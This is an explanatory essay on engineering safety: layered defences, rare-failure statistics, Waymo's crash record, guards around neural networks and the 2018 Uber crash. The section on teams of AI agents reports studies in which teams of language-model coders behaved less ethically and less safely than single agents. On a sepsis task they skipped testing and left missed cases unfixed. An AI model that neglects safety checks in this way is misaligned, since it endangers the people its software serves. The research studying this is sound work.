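Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and Karl Weick, replied that some organisations handle dangerous work with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, power grids and firefighting teams. These organisations prioritised both safety and performance, learned from near misses and simulations, and built in a lot of redundancy. On a carrier, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and even the most junior sailor can abort a landing. Anyone who notices a problem must deal with it until it is solved or someone else takes over, which makes shirking harder.

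Dulac and colleagues answer that these systems are not the kind Perrow described. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors, so they have time to correct a mistake. If a sailor wrongly aborts a landing, the pilot has to fly another circuit, whereas a chemical worker who closes the wrong valve may cause an accident. They also note that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate. The carrier studies show that several people can check the same thing without each leaving it to the others, but this lesson applies best where one person can safely stop the work.

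### Teams of AI agents

The effect of shared responsibility is easier to measure in teams of AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks), because researchers can run the same team many times. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that teams behaved less ethically than single agents across 12 tasks. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by running each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic Claude models.

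In their main task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of them sepsis cases. Under the instructions, a missed case was fatal, treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, and treating 27 and discharging the rest costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

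In one arrangement a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager divided it into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent with Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 points lower with Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. With the other two models the gap was 5 points or less.

Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the team was organised. Reviews by fellow coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system. Teams did best when one coder was named safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, especially when the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone. The table shows the average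 gain over the ordinary team, in percentage points, across all five models. The second task was to build a news recommender that avoids misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 (could be chance) | 4.3 |
| Team with safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (could be chance) |
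| Team with both lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The transcripts of the sepsis runs suggest why the lead helped. Ordinary teams were less likely than the single agent to try the finished program on real records, to notice missed cases, or to fix the problem once they noticed it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted statistically for 84% of the single agent's advantage over the team. The specification instead seems to have made agents' separate decisions more cautious; it did not make them test more.

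The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good on the sepsis task but weak on the recommender, where the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap and having a safety lead made little difference by itself. The researchers assigned the team arrangements at random but only observed the testing and fixing, so the 84% figure does not prove cause. A program could also get a perfect sepsis score by treating everyone, so a higher score may reflect more caution as well as better checking. All the models came from one company. Still, the results are a warning to developers who plan to make an AI team safer by adding reviewers.

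### Accidents without a failed part

Each coder in such a team can complete its part as instructed, and the assembled program can still miss most of the sepsis cases. Leveson objects to pictures of failing layers mainly because they leave out accidents of this kind. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. When the craft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced a false signal. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the software had worked as designed, so a backup copy of either would not have helped.

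Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst begins with states that the system must never enter, such as having its engines off above the ground, and turns them into constraints. The analyst then identifies the controller, meaning the person or component that enforces each constraint. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four things a controller needs: a goal that includes the constraint, a way to act on the system, a way to observe it, and an adequate model of how it behaves. The lander's software lacked an adequate model because it treated a leg signal as proof of landing.

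The analyst then looks for control actions that could break a constraint. A controller may take an unsafe action, fail to take a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop too soon or too late. Controllers include people, companies and regulators as well as software. Dobbe applies the approach to a fatal 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot did not brake for a lorry crossing the road. Investigators found that the car could not recognise crossing lorries and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. One constraint would allow Autopilot only where its vision errors cannot create a hazard, and another would require keeping the driver engaged.

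Dulac and colleagues rank redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They argue that an added layer only creates a new chain of events that includes the layer's own failure. That is true, but the new chain may be far less likely than the original one. A relief valve can also protect a vessel from overpressure that nobody foresaw, and the lifeboats they discuss are a similar kind of layer.

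Control analysis and defence in depth are compatible if engineers use control analysis to choose and check the layers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe such a process in critical systems. For example, engineers who add fire suppression to an aircraft's electronics bay must then analyse the hazards that the fire suppression could create, and repeat the analysis until no new hazards appear. Engineers still need failure probabilities to decide how many layers are enough, but a control analysis can show that a proposed layer would not address the accident at all.

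### Deciding whether to add a layer

A rough calculation shows what a proposed layer has to achieve. Let f be the present frequency of the accident and p the chance that the new layer fails when needed. Let k be the factor by which hidden faults, less careful checking or riskier operation increase the demands on it, and s the frequency of equally severe accidents that the layer itself causes. Then

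new accident frequency = f × k × p + s.

Suppose that an accident happens once in 10,000 years without a new layer, and that the layer fails one time in ten. If the layer has no side effects, it makes accidents ten times rarer. But if adding it triples how often it is needed and also causes one additional accident every 20,000 years, the total accident rate falls by only 20%. The rarer the original accident, the fewer accidents the layer can cause before it does more harm than good, so layers against very rare accidents need particular care.

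Engineers seldom know k or s in advance, but they can check a proposal in several ways:

- Compare the layer with removing the hazard, storing less of it or simplifying the design.
- Work out what happens if the layer acts at the wrong time, breaks apart or gives a false signal.
- Make sure that a fault in any layer becomes visible within a fixed time, and investigate every occasion on which a later layer had to act.
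- Give one person responsibility for the combined result, with authority to change any part of it.
- Keep the old operating limits after adding the layer, unless a new analysis justifies changing them.
- Run trials with and without the layer, and measure the performance of the whole system.

Bunn recommends testing guards with the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. The guards know when a test is coming, so they may shirk less than usual. Trials can measure frequent effects such as careless checking, but they are unlikely to reveal rare ones such as a loose piece of zirconium.

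## What testing can and cannot show about rare failures

The number of failure-free tests needed to rule out a rare failure is easy to calculate, and for the most dangerous technologies it is far more than anyone can run.

### The rule of three

Suppose the pressure vessel's automatic trip fails with probability p on each demand, independently of earlier demands. The chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to exp(−np) when p is small. A clean record is evidence against any value of p that would have made it unlikely. If "unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the largest p still compatible with the record satisfies

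exp(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If a safety trip passes n tests without failing, the 95% upper bound on its probability of failure is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one in a thousand. For a system that runs continuously, T hours without a failure give a bound of 3/T per hour. One failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

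The rule holds only if the tests resemble real use and the tester notices every failure. It also assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly speaking a software update restarts the count.

Showing that a failure meets civil aviation's limit of 10^-9 per flight hour would take 3 billion flight hours without that failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. The fleet of 1,000 airliners in the earlier example logs 90 million hours in thirty years, by which time the aircraft are at the end of their service lives. Even if the failure never occurred in those hours, the upper bound on its rate would be 3.3 × 10^-8 per hour, 33 times the limit.

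### Attempts to shorten the test

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993), examines ways to shorten the testing, such as running many copies at once. For a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, the mean time to failure is ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy and 114 years with ten thousand.

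Programmers can also fix each bug as they find it, fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter, so the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each bug takes longer to find than the last. At ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, and even the fastest-improving of the six programs in the experiment would have needed 45,000 years of testing to find its last bug.

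Faster testing helps when a system rarely receives inputs. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, it could meet the same target in about 1.3 years of testing. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have little idle time between inputs to skip.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that someone who initially considers all failure rates equally likely should give a system that has run for T hours without failing a probability of T / (T + t) of surviving another t hours. The system therefore has only an even chance of running for another T hours. Littlewood and Strigini also considered good development practice, experience with similar products and mathematical proof, and judged that none of these could make up for the limits of testing. They argued that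 nobody could know in advance that they had ultra-reliable software, not that such software is impossible. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the reliability levels that science can justify as "relatively modest".

Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability avionics requires, but questions whether the software alone has to be that reliable. Other layers may stop a software failure from becoming an accident, and engineers can correct a fault after it causes a failure, but only if someone notices the failure and survives it.

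### What prior evidence adds

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the test results, but an expert can rarely assign a probability to every possible failure rate. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from the beliefs an expert can state and assume the worst about the rest.

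Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a trip fails no more than once in 100,000 demands, but has not said how often it would fail if that belief is wrong. In the worst case, there is a 1% chance that the trip always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand could then be about 1 in 100, a thousand times the expert's figure.

Clean tests quickly improve on this, because the first one rules out a trip that always fails. After 1,000 clean tests, the most harmful possibility left is a trip that fails about once in 1,000 demands, which is often enough to matter but still leaves a fair chance of passing every test. The worst-case chance of failure on the next demand falls to about 1.4 in 100,000. With only 90% prior confidence, it would be about 5 in 100,000. The rule of three, which ignores the expert's judgement, gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 from the same tests.

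Most of that improvement depends on the expert being right. Even after a million hours without a failure, reaching 10^-9 per hour this way requires at least 99.7% prior confidence that the true rate is even lower. An engineer might justify such confidence in a simple mechanism whose physics is well understood, but there is little basis for it in a neural network.

### Combining tests of two layers

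Using two layers seems to reduce the testing needed to show that a failure is very rare. Showing that one layer's failure probability is at most 10^-3 per demand takes 3,000 demands without a failure, so testing two layers takes 6,000. If the two layers fail independently, the chance that both fail is at most 10^-6, which would take 3 million failure-free demands to show directly. The saving of 2,994,000 tests depends on the assumption of independence.

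Without assuming that the layers fail independently, the separate tests show only that the joint failure probability is at most 10^-3. Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which some inputs are more difficult than others, gives a reason to expect the layers to fail on some of the same inputs. Testing the layers together measures joint failures directly, but 3,000 joint tests without a failure give the same upper bound of 10^-3.

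Butler and Finelli show how easily such a test can mislead. Suppose three versions of a program vote, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, the system fails about three times in 100 million hours. But if a shared fault makes two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours, the system fails more than 300 times as often, and a year-long test still has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Knight and Leveson's experiment exposed dependence between fairly unreliable programs, but experiments cannot establish independence between very reliable ones.

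Evidence for independence therefore has to come from the design. Another approach is to make one layer so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose layer A fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that layer B is perfect. Even if a faulty B would fail every time A does, the chance that both fail is at most 0.001 × 0.01, or 10^-5. The multiplication is valid because B either contains a fault or does not, regardless of which demand arrives. But the 99% is still a judgement, and no feasible number of tests could confirm that B is perfect.

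### RAND's 275 million miles

Car crashes are common enough that some of these questions can be settled from road records. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied the rule of three to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

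People often misquote the 275-million-mile figure. The website Live in the Future, for example, presents it as enough to show a fatality rate 20% below the human one. But a fleet that was 20% safer would have only a 9% chance of covering that distance without a death. Once deaths occur, distinguishing a 20% improvement from luck takes billions of miles.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crashes with police records of crashes by human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The comparison excludes freeways and counts crashes regardless of fault. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them.

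| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are approximate, based on those counts and treating the human rate as exact. They allow for chance but not for mistakes in the comparison. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

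Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, used a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the companies' crash reports and judged which crashes would have led a reasonable person to call the police. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

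Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of recent car models. The insurer Swiss Re led that study in collaboration with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

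These methods have different weaknesses and agree closely enough to establish that, on the surface streets where Waymo operates, its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver.

### Outcomes that are still too rare

Fatal crashes are harder to judge. When Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week, Koopman estimated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) called 96 million miles far too small a sample. Waymo's mileage has grown so fast that both figures are out of date, but the company still says it has too few miles to test fatalities separately.

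In the insurance institute's data, Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.1 over that distance, so a driver no better than average would have had a 33% chance of having none. This human rate is higher per mile than RAND's because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only urban surface streets. At the human rate used here, the present 271.3 million miles would bring about six fatal crashes. Zero or one would be good evidence of an improvement, but even two could plausibly be luck. That mileage is therefore enough to detect a very large reduction in fatal crashes, but not a modest one.

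Dividing the data creates the same problem. In the institute's study, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, but 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Based on three crashes, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists appeared 19% higher than the human rate, but the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger record now includes nine injury crashes with cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65.

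The comparison also has limits that more miles will not remove. Human averages include drunk and distracted drivers, so a system can beat the average and still make mistakes that a careful driver would avoid. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo pools the miles from successive versions of its software, and its current cities get little snow. Most other companies do not publish their mileage, so *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) can compare their cars' mix of crash types with that of human drivers but cannot show whether their cars crash less often.

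Dangerous behaviour can go a long time without causing a crash. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* describes how Waymo cars drove past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. Waymo updated the software in November 2025 and reported no collisions. A year later, the US road-safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Waymo also recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026, after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites. Both faults are compatible with a low injury rate, since a child is not always crossing when a car passes a stopped bus.

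### Minor failures and severe ones

Because severe accidents are rare, safety managers often count minor ones instead. In 1931 H. W. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, published a ratio of one major injury to 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many managers concluded that preventing the small accidents would prevent the large ones in proportion.

A fall in minor failures is evidence of a fall in severe ones only if the same mechanism produces both. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. Better footwear and handrails prevent falls, but they don't prevent the overfilling of a hydrocarbon tower, which led to the explosion.

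The rate of severe accidents is the sum, over all failure mechanisms, of how often each mechanism operates times the chance that it causes a severe accident. Suppose one mechanism causes 1,000 minor failures a year, of which one in 100,000 becomes severe, and another causes no minor failures but a severe accident every twenty years. The first adds 0.01 severe accidents a year and the second adds 0.05. Halving the minor failures would look like a great success but would reduce severe accidents by only about 8%.

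Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers depends on how a crash happens. Its injury crashes at intersections are 96% below the human figure, but its rear-end injury crashes are only 48% below it. The institute found that Waymo cars were hit from behind far more often than they hit the vehicle in front, and better software can only partly prevent that. Waymo also points out that its cars eliminate speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. A large reduction in deaths is therefore plausible. But human drivers have no equivalent of a software fault that affects the whole fleet at once, and the count of ordinary collisions might give no warning of one.

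### Simulation and rare-event sampling

Simulation lets engineers test dangerous situations without waiting for them to occur. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about human mistakes, but crashes caused by people cannot include those that only the software would cause.

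To estimate a failure rate, engineers can use importance sampling. They simulate difficult situations more often than they occur, then give each result less weight to compensate. If situation x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the simulation, the estimate is

failure probability ≈ average of [failure(x) × p(x) / q(x)],

where failure(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. Suppose low sun hides a crossing pedestrian on one trip in 100,000, and the software fails in 1% of those cases. Ordinary simulation would produce one such failure in ten million trips. If engineers simulate only trips with low sun and a hidden pedestrian, 1,000 runs produce about ten failures. Multiplying the 1% failure rate by the 1 in 100,000 gives the correct answer, 10^-7. Researchers use a similar method on language models, where the difficult cases are unusual outputs.

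Splitting is another method, suited to accidents that develop in stages. Engineers save the runs that reach the first stage, restart many copies from there, and do the same at each later stage. If 1% of runs reach the first of three stages, and 1% of the copies restarted at each stage reach the next, engineers can estimate a probability of one in a million from a few thousand runs.

Both methods save testing time by relying on knowledge that does not come from the tests. If low sun hides pedestrians ten times as often as the engineers think, the failure rate from this cause is ten times their estimate. If the simulator does not model glare on a wet road, the software will never fail because of glare in simulation, and extra runs will narrow the confidence interval around an estimate that leaves those failures out.

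## Putting learned components inside a safety architecture

Testing cannot show that a neural network fails less than once in a billion hours. Engineers who use one in a dangerous system therefore design the rest of the system to minimize the harm from the network's failures.

### The eight-step process

Bloomfield and Rushby describe eight steps that engineers follow to make a critical system safe. The examples here are for an autopilot that holds an aircraft's altitude.

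| Step | What engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Environment | Describe the world in which the system works | Weather, aerodynamics, pilots, the ways sensors fail |
| 2. System requirements | State what effect the system must have | Keep the altitude within a set range |
| 3. Hazard analysis | Find circumstances that could lead to harm | The nose pitches down without a command |
| 4. Safety requirements | Limit the system's behaviour and failure rates | No single fault may cause a catastrophe |
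| 5. Requirements validation | Check that those limits deal with every hazard | Look for new hazards that the safeguards create |
| 6. System specification | Describe how the system will work | A formula that turns an altitude error into a control movement |
| 7. Implementation and verification | Build the system and show that it meets the safety requirements | Code reviews, analysis and tests |
| 8. Assurance case | Argue from the evidence that the whole system is safe enough | Support a decision to put the aircraft into service |

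A learned component breaks Steps 6 and 7. An engineer can write down the autopilot's formula and a reviewer can check the code against it, but nobody can write down how a neural network should turn a camera image into the label "pedestrian". Nor can a reviewer tell from the network's weights when it will be wrong. Verification then depends on testing from outside, which in Bloomfield and Rushby's view gives very low confidence. This weakens Step 7, the step with the best record. Modern aircraft accidents, including the 737 MAX crashes, trace back to Step 5 instead.

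Steps 1 to 5 also fail for general-purpose models. The developer of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to suggest recipes or to summarise patients' records, two uses with quite different hazards. The customer knows the use but cannot see how the model works, so neither company can complete all eight steps alone. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that model developers work through the process for a few representative uses, and they ask which general claims about a model would help the people who build on it.

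They also examined the safety frameworks that AI companies and governments had published by 2024. None mentioned diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which the two compare to "the fox guarding the henhouse". The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal came closer, with a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. By their count, it covered only Steps 1, 4 and 7 and left out hazard analysis, one of the hardest steps.

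### What the National Academies found

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, compares the error rates accepted in machine learning and conventional engineering. An error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Critical subsystems in conventional engineering can have failure rates below 10^-9. The committee considers it essentially impossible to close this gap through statistical learning alone.

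The two figures measure different things. One wrong label need not cause an accident, because a car's cameras record the same pedestrian many times. But a dark coat at night is dark in every image, so the errors tend to repeat, and averaging over many images removes fewer of them than it would if they were independent.

Training makes rare cases worse because it rewards a low average error. Suppose a network misses 0.1% of pedestrians in ordinary scenes and 30% in an unusual kind of scene that makes up 1% of the total. Its average miss rate is only 0.4%. A network can also learn a misleading shortcut. The National Academies cite a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background.

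The committee's other main findings concern what engineers should do about these errors:

- Specify each learned component by its training data, including how much data it needs and how the examples must vary. The specification will still be incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input.
- Divide the operating domain into scenarios and set an accuracy target for each, so that good results in common scenes cannot hide bad ones in rare scenes. A separate team should collect the test data.
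- Make each component report its uncertainty accurately. If it gives 99% confidence, it should be right 99% of the time. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down.
- Detect unfamiliar inputs, collect examples and retrain the component.

Detecting unfamiliar objects is difficult because a network learns only the features that help with its training task, so it may represent a new kind of object just as it represents a familiar one. Engineers can leave some known objects out of training and test whether the detector notices them, but they cannot check before deployment that those objects resemble the unfamiliar ones it will encounter. Retraining also changes the component, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

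The committee's broadest finding is that machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have little contact and differ in their methods, standards and cultures. It wants the two groups to redesign learned components so that they keep a verified accuracy throughout their operating domain. Bloomfield and Rushby would instead reduce how much the system depends on those components. The two approaches can work together, but only the second is available for a system that someone wants to deploy now.

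### Guards and fallback controllers

A guard is useful when a good decision is hard to make but easy to check. Nuclear engineers, for example, define a safe region in terms of a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without following every process inside the reactor core. They shut the reactor down if it approaches the edge of that region. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a region a viability domain.

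A guard can easily check whether an aircraft is inside a geofence, a boundary drawn on a map. Take a drone that inspects power lines with a learned navigation program and must not fly over a nearby town. Its engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a simple safety condition: the drone stays inside the fence.
2. Measure that condition separately. The guard has its own satellite receiver and does not use the camera images on which the navigation program depends.
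3. Build a fallback controller from conventional software that can only brake, hover and land.
4. Calculate how far from the fence the guard must take over.
5. Define the operating domain in which the calculation holds.
6. Wire the guard so that it can disconnect the navigation program from the motors, and the program cannot overrule it.

For the fourth step, let v be the drone's speed towards the fence, t the guard's reaction time, a the fallback controller's braking and e the largest error in the measured position. The guard must act when the distance to the fence falls to

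v × t + v^2 / (2a) + e.

A drone flying at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of half a second, braking of 4 m/s² and a position error of 5 metres, needs a margin of 65 metres to stop before the fence. If a strong tailwind halves the braking, it needs 115 metres, and a guard set for calm weather would let it drift up to 50 metres past the fence. The operating domain must therefore include a wind limit.

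The safety argument does not depend on how the navigation program behaves, because the guard would stop the drone in time even if the program always chose the worst possible direction. If the program heads for the fence once in 100 hours, and the guard and fallback together fail once in 10,000 demands, the drone crosses the fence about once in a million hours. Multiplying these rates assumes that whatever misleads the program does not also disable the guard. If both use satellite signals, for instance, one jammer could defeat both.

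### A guard that needs the same perception

Cars are harder to guard. The condition "do not hit a pedestrian" is simple to write, but a guard can check it only if it has the pedestrians' locations. If the guard takes its list of objects from the main perception network and that network misses a person, the guard will approve a path straight through that person.

A second perception network helps, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the main network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and the guard's network misses one in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian in one case in ten million. If the guard's network misses half of the pedestrians the main network misses, both miss one in 20,000, which is 500 times as often.

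Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a car's guard may itself need AI, as long as it differs from the main system. They want AI-based checkers to be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they check. This is a hard condition to meet when both have to interpret the same street. *Mitigating potential deviations*, guidance for the car industry by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, gives the North American blackout of 2003 as an example of too little diversity, because backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

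Engineers can also simplify the guard's task, for example by having it brake for any solid object in the car's path. This guard has less to learn but is more likely to mistake a plastic bag or a cloud of steam for an obstacle. If a car needs its guard once in 10,000 hours and the guard gives a false alarm once in 100 hours, about 99% of its emergency stops are unnecessary. Each unnecessary stop could cause a rear-end collision, so developers have a reason to make the guard less sensitive.

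### When stopping is not safe

A guard also needs a safe state to put the system in. A chemical plant can shut down, and a drone can usually land. But a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway replaces one hazard with another, and an airliner over the ocean cannot stop.

The fallback controller then has to do more, because leaving the motorway means finding the hard shoulder and checking that no vehicle is coming, which again requires perception. The problem is easier for the airliner, because conventional autopilots can already keep it flying and pilots can land it. Where no conventional controller can take over, the fallback becomes nearly as complex as the component it replaces, and the guard loses much of its advantage.

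Bloomfield and Rushby recommend planning for several stages: a normal state, an error the system can recover from without interruption, a state of minimum loss, and recovery after an accident. A car without a good place to stop might slow down, switch on its hazard lights and keep to its lane. This limits the severity of a collision but does not rule one out.

### Operating domains

Restricting a system to its operating domain prevents some of these situations. For example, a company may allow a car to drive itself only on mapped roads, below a certain speed and in good weather. The restriction adds a layer of defence only if something enforces it.

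Some limits are easy to enforce, such as keeping to approved roads, which the car can check with a satellite receiver and a map. Fog is harder to detect because the car may need a learned component to recognise it, and the fog that hides pedestrians may also confuse that component. The National Academies advise developers to collect examples of conditions just outside the domain in every direction, then tune the detector to catch nearly all departures without too many false alarms.

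A small miss rate matters in a large fleet. If one trip in 1,000 runs into fog beyond the car's limit and the detector misses 5% of those cases, one trip in 20,000 continues in fog the car was not designed to handle. A fleet that makes 200,000 trips a day would have ten such trips daily.

A system can also meet surprises inside its domain, because the domain's definition limits the operating conditions but cannot list everything that might appear in them. For example, a street on a dry afternoon may contain a carnival float that resembles nothing in the training data.

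### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened.

The car was inside its operating domain. Uber allowed testing on this mapped route at up to 45 mph, by day or night, except in heavy rain or snow. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber had recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents across all its test sites, and none involved a car hitting a pedestrian.

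Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. By a rough calculation, the car could have stopped in 42 metres within the software's limits on braking. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It therefore treated her either as stationary or as travelling along the next lane, and did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

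Uber and others had several further layers that might have prevented the crash:

| Layer | Condition before the crash | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's emergency response | Restricted by design | Waited one second, then sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking | Switched off while Uber's software drove | Nothing |
| Operator in the driver's seat | On duty but distracted | Steered 0.02 seconds before impact |
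| Second operator | Removed by Uber | Nothing |
| Checks of video from inside the cars | Available but rarely used | Did not correct the operator's behaviour |
| State approval of road tests | No safety-focused application process in Arizona | Nothing |

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back braking for one second at that point, because a false alarm could cause a violent and needless manoeuvre. The operator received no alert when this pause began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the software did not brake hard to reduce the severity.

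Full braking at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from the start of the emergency would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph, if the brakes had responded at once. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, and with that limit the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so the pause was only part of the problem.

The car's standard automatic braking system, made by Volvo, might have done better. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, the system avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible, because the radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber later resolved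 the conflict and made Volvo's system available during its tests.

The only remaining safeguard was the operator. A television programme was streaming on her phone during the trip, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. If emergencies arrive at random and need an immediate response, those glances alone imply a probability of failure on demand of about one-third. In a later test on the same road, a police officer could see a pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

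The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and inadequate safety culture as contributing causes. The engineering lesson is in the contributing causes. Uber had removed or restricted other layers until only she could make the car brake hard, much as Boeing had relied on pilots. Her attention also depended on how the software performed. People pay less attention to a machine that usually works, which investigators call automation complacency, so the software's good performance on earlier trips made her a less reliable backup.

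Afterwards, Uber put a second operator back in each car, monitored operators' attention while they drove, kept an object's movement history when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a collision.

### What the standards require

Uber's software reported no sensor or system failure on the night of the crash. A standard that covers only malfunctions could therefore miss the hazard, which is why the car industry now has separate standards for malfunctions and for systems that work as designed but cannot handle a situation safely.

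| Document | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262, for road vehicles | Find hazards that malfunctioning electronics could cause, and match the rigour of development to the risk |
| ISO 21448 (2022), for road vehicles | Find hazards that arise without a malfunction, when a situation exceeds the system's abilities or people misuse it in foreseeable ways |
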